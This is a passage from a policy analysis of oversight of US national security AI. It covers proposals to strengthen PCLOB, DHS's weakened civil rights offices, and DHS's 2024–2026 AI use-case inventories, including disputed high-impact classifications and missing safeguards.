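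PCLOB can already see classified records and question agency staff, and it can ask the attorney general to subpoena outsiders. Patel and Toomey would add explicit access to training data, test results and the models themselves. Subpoenas would matter more for AI because contractors often hold this information. Each agency would have to name a senior official to tell the authority about every existing or planned system. Otherwise the authority might not know to ask about a program.

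This would take far more staff than PCLOB has had. At the end of 2023 it had 25 employees, only one identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. The DHS inspector general had $214.9 million, about 17 times as much, to oversee one department. Only PCLOB's chair works full time, and the board had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs since its creation in 2007. Patel and Toomey want all members to work full time for six-year terms. They also want a committee of outside experts and higher pay for technical staff.

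The authority would also have to seek declassification of its own reports and challenge agencies that classify too much. PCLOB must already publish what it lawfully can, but critics, including one of its members, faulted it for not seeking to declassify a report on XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet data. This duty is probably important because a body that can only recommend changes has little leverage if nobody else can read its recommendations. However, the agencies would still decide what to declassify.

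PCLOB can now do very little. In 2025 President Trump removed two of its Democratic members, and its Democratic chair left. According to The Record, their departures left the board without a quorum, so it could not open or close projects, though staff could continue work it had already approved. A district judge ordered the two members reinstated, but an appeals court put that order on hold, and the full court declined to intervene, as MLex's *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025) reported.

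The remaining member, Republican Beth Williams, is the only one listed in PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), an April staff report. The report largely praised the program, and civil liberties groups questioned its findings, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Even if the staff were right, a one-member board cannot offer the bipartisan judgment Congress designed it to provide.

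Patel was one of the lawyers on a September 2025 Brennan Center brief for members of Congress, which argued that Congress had meant to protect the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) from presidential control. Her colleague made the same argument on November 13 in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James 2026). The argument has become harder to win because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. If that ruling covers PCLOB, it would presumably also cover a new AI authority in the executive branch, whatever the law creating it said.

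### Deeks's reliance on Congress

Deeks would depend more on legislators, whom a president cannot fire. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she proposed a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action statute. If Congress could not agree on one, she thought it should at least require regular reports. She also suggested a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Patel agreed that reports to Congress would be an improvement, but asked whether members and their staff could evaluate what they received. Deeks acknowledged that Congress may have little interest in oversight while both parties want to beat China at AI.

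The two plans overlap, since Deeks's book also suggests an expert board like PCLOB. The bigger difference is that Patel's layers would give the public some information, whereas legislators who receive a classified report generally cannot discuss it with voters.

Deeks also hopes that technology companies will act as a check. Patel doubted this because the companies were pushing hard to sell AI to security agencies. Events have partly contradicted her, since Anthropic, an AI company, refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. NSPM-11 now tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so a company that wants to impose such limits risks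 losing the government's business.

Congress itself would have to demand the information. Deeks pointed out in Just Security in 2024 that Biden's memorandum did not require agencies to report anything to Congress, and NSPM-11 does not either.

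## How well have agencies complied?

Patel's own complaints about compliance mostly concern types of documents that predate the AI inventories. In April 2024, she and Toomey wrote in Just Security that the FBI and DHS often publish privacy impact assessments and similar notices years after a system starts running. They added that the agencies skip notices for new capabilities, reasoning that an earlier notice covers them. Coverage is also fragmented, which Patel and Toomey's proposed annual report was meant to fix.

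One of their examples is the FBI's Threat Intake Processing System, which uses AI to process and score tips from phone calls, electronic leads and social media posts. The bureau never mentions AI in the privacy impact assessment it published for the system.

An assessment that appears years late probably violates the E-Government Act of 2002, which requires one at the planning stage. Leaving the AI out of an assessment probably does not, because the law is about the information and not the software that analyzes it. The agency itself judges whether an old notice covers a new capability.

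The clearest breach on record involved commercially purchased phone location data, not AI as such. In September 2023 the DHS inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had used the data before completing privacy impact assessments. One of them, the Secret Service, had completed no privacy documents. Patel's colleagues Spencer Reynolds and Alia Shahzad describe the case in a 2023 Brennan Center report, *Holding Homeland Security Accountable*.

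### DHS's internal watchdogs

DHS has a Privacy Office and an Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which are supposed to catch such failures. Patel wrote in Just Security in October 2024 that they had too little power, and too little support from leadership, to stop religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and intelligence reports on journalists.

Reynolds and Shahzad report that in 2022 the civil rights office at DHS had 115 staff in a department of about 260,000. The office could not subpoena documents from the department, and DHS's agencies could ignore its advice without anyone telling Congress. At one point DHS's intelligence office persuaded senior officials to stop the civil rights office from reviewing its reports.

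The inspector general found similar weaknesses in AI oversight. According to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, the January 2025 audit found that the Privacy Office had no formal process for tracking its compliance reviews. The civil rights office had drafted a framework for assessing AI risks but had not finished it. The auditors partly blamed a lack of resources. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that they also praised DHS for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups.

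Two months later, on March 21, 2025, DHS told nearly all the staff of its civil rights office and two ombudsman offices for immigrants that it was abolishing their jobs, according to WOLA, a human rights research group. CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services* reported that DHS said the offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations".

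After a lawsuit, DHS announced that it would keep all three offices, according to Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposed the closures. But a DHS official told the court that the civil rights office would have only a head, 20 full-time employees and one person to write reports, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That is less than a fifth of its 2022 staff. The cuts matter for the inventories because in 2024 the office helped review which AI systems affected people's rights.

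### The 2024 inventory

DHS published its 2024 inventory that December, and Patel's Brennan Center colleagues analyzed it in Just Security the following month. They counted 158 active uses, compared with 67 in the 2023 inventory, and said DHS led its peers in transparency.

The jump partly reflects better reporting. Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, explained in *AI at DHS* (2024) that his staff had searched for uses that earlier inventories had missed. They had also merged similar entries and marked those that had never been more than ideas. GAO checked two older cybersecurity entries for a February 2024 report and found that one was not AI.

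DHS also initially left out 66 systems that it should have reported, according to the inspector general's count, cited in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). One was the face recognition system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants. Such omissions break the rule, whereas a vague entry may not.

DHS's totals for 2024 differ slightly. Hysen counted 39 uses that affected rights or safety, and another 27 that OMB presumed did but that he had decided did not. DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), a web page that DHS last updated on the day Hysen's post appeared, gives 40 and 24. The count of 40 is as of December 1, about two weeks before the post, which may explain part of the difference.

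Hysen's numbers fit better with an outside count. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) counts 198 entries, evidently including inactive ones. It reports that DHS initially classed 33 percent of them as affecting rights or safety and ended with 20 percent. Hysen's 39 and 27 add up to 66, a third of 198.

The Brennan Center analysts were more critical of what the entries contained. Excluding systems with extensions, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ran about a third of the deployed systems that DHS said affected rights or safety. CBP's entry for each of these repeated the paragraph about risks from its CBP One entry. The identical wording suggests that CBP had not considered which details were sensitive for each system.

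Other parts of DHS gave more detail. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides immigration applications, disclosed that its fraud detection tool ARGOS could misread sarcasm and performed unevenly across industries. But the remedies the agency listed included "statistical precision deviation monitoring", which means almost nothing to an outsider. The analysts conceded that the inventory "technically complies" with OMB's memo, because the memo was vague about what agencies had to explain.

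They also objected to five unexplained extensions, which gave DHS up to another year to make the systems comply. The extensions covered two social media tools, a translation app, a body scanner and software that finds faces in video evidence. The inventory gave no reasons, but Hysen's post said in general terms that DHS needed more information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. He did not say what was missing for each tool, or why DHS couldn't stop using it in the meantime. Still, OMB had approved the extensions, so DHS was within the rules.

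The same is true of the absence of DHS's intelligence office, which the rules exempt. Hysen promised to release information in April 2025 about how DHS would meet the separate requirements for national security AI.

DHS's review produced at least one useful result. ICE used a "Hurricane Score" to estimate how likely an immigrant was to abscond after release from detention. Hysen's staff found that ICE was not testing the score enough for bias, so they compared scores with what people actually did. Hysen said the score's accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin, but he gave no figures. Without a deadline for meeting OMB's safeguards, DHS might not have run the test.

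### Why DHS said border towers did not affect rights

An agency can exempt a system from the safeguards by classing it as not affecting rights, as DHS did with CBP's autonomous surveillance towers at the border. OMB presumed that AI affected rights if law enforcement used it to monitor people's physical location, so Hysen had to justify an exception.

He based his decision on an agent's review of every alert before anyone acts. He said he would have decided differently if the AI predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts automatically dispatched agents. Because of public interest in the towers, he told CBP to apply the safeguards anyway by February 2025.

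Human review works well when the AI mistakes a cow for a person, because the agent sees a cow and does nothing. But it doesn't change what happens after a correct alert, which was the Brennan Center analysts' concern. The Marshall Project (2026) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also says the towers can take high-resolution images that the government could analyze later.

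Hysen's reading is defensible because OMB's definition required a decision about "a specific individual or entity", and a tower alert shows only that somebody is there. The analysts have a better case against the definition itself, which depends on the AI's output and not on the operation the AI supports.

DHS has been less consistent about other systems. Hysen classed the Hurricane Score as affecting rights because it was one of many factors officers considered. In the 2025 data, which the website *AI Use Case Inventory* reproduces, CBP labels a social media analysis tool high-impact even though officers review its results and do not rely on them alone.

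Yet DHS decided that ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps ICE find people to arrest, was not high-impact because it only produces addresses. ELITE maps potential deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score, according to a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media and cited in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026). This exception is much harder to defend than the one for the towers, since a wrong address could send armed agents to another family's home.

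The defense that a human checks the output also holds only if the human disagrees with the software when it is wrong. The Brennan Center analysts pointed out that people tend to defer to automated results. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls DHS's reliance on human review a fallacy.

### The 2026 inventories

DHS released its next annual inventory on January 28, 2026, the deadline OMB had set. The table compares it with Hysen's version. "High-impact" in the table also covers systems given the older label for AI that affects rights or safety.

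| | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active uses | 158 | 205 |
| High-impact | 39 | 51 |
| Presumed high-impact, but an official decided otherwise | 27 | 46 |
| CBP entries, including inactive ones | 75 | 83 |
| ICE entries, including inactive ones | 27 | 51 |

The first three figures for 2026 come from FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), which counted active uses. Hendrix counted all 238 entries: 55 were high-impact, 134 were not, and 49 were presumed high-impact but an official decided otherwise. The two counts are consistent if 33 entries were inactive. On these numbers, officials in 2024 overrode the presumption for about 41 percent of the uses that might have needed safeguards, and in 2026 for 47 percent.

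Hendrix also found that the fields on risk management were more than 80 percent empty. This figure overstates noncompliance, because agencies mainly have to complete those fields for high-impact AI, and 77 percent of the entries were not high-impact. Even a fully compliant inventory would have left most of the fields blank. New America's finding that DHS left three questions about harm, disparities and appeals unanswered in 90 percent of its 2024 entries may overstate noncompliance for the same reason.

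Individual entries are better evidence. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. ICE had used the app since May 2025, but by January 2026 the agency had not finished an impact assessment, set up monitoring for harm or created a way to appeal. Hendrix cites a 404 Media report that the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid.

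ICE could still have been following OMB's timetable, because agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place. GAO found in February that DHS's AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). An agency can evidently satisfy the reporting rule by disclosing that it has not finished putting the safeguards in place.

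On April 14, OMB published the government-wide inventory, which lists 3,611 active or planned uses. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) report a 70 percent increase since the last Biden-era inventory, which implies an earlier total of about 2,100. Some of the growth may come from wider reporting, since M-25-21 added the independent regulatory agencies. Sanders and Schneier complain that most descriptions are only a sentence long and that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. They also think many of the listed uses could be valuable, such as translation when no interpreter is available.

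The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, has also struggled to provide details. It says on its inventory page that all 42 of its components responded to its request for information, but that details such as risk mitigation strategies "will be forthcoming".

### After the April deadline

OMB told agencies to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet the minimum safeguards by April 3. FedScoop reported that DHS did not publish the missing information for most of its systems until July. The revised inventory does not show whether DHS had the safeguards in place by April and only missed a reporting deadline, or kept using tools without them. Using tools without the safeguards would have broken a more important rule, unless DHS had waivers.

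Some of the July changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE gave the vendor, risks and mitigations for a translation service, and Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the entry "what a good disclosure looks like". But the entry also showed that ICE had been using the service since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. DHS deserves some credit for correcting that error.

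Other revisions removed information. CBP decided that an identity app for travelers was not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted what it had written about the app's safeguards. ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" status and deleted its safeguard entries, even though DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025. The new label might be legitimate, because OMB exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and length, but the public can't tell because ICE did not explain the change. DHS also retired the Hurricane Score without a public explanation.

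DHS promised in December 2024 to keep a log of edits between annual inventories. A log with a reason for each change would have taken little effort and resolved many of these questions.

Outside experts still disagree about how to judge agencies' compliance. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. This may be consistent with GAO's review, because GAO examined the January inventory before the April deadline had passed.

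DHS's own rules have become easier to satisfy. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, the department's updated AI directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even its bans on particular uses. OMB's safeguards, and its conditions for waiving them, still apply.
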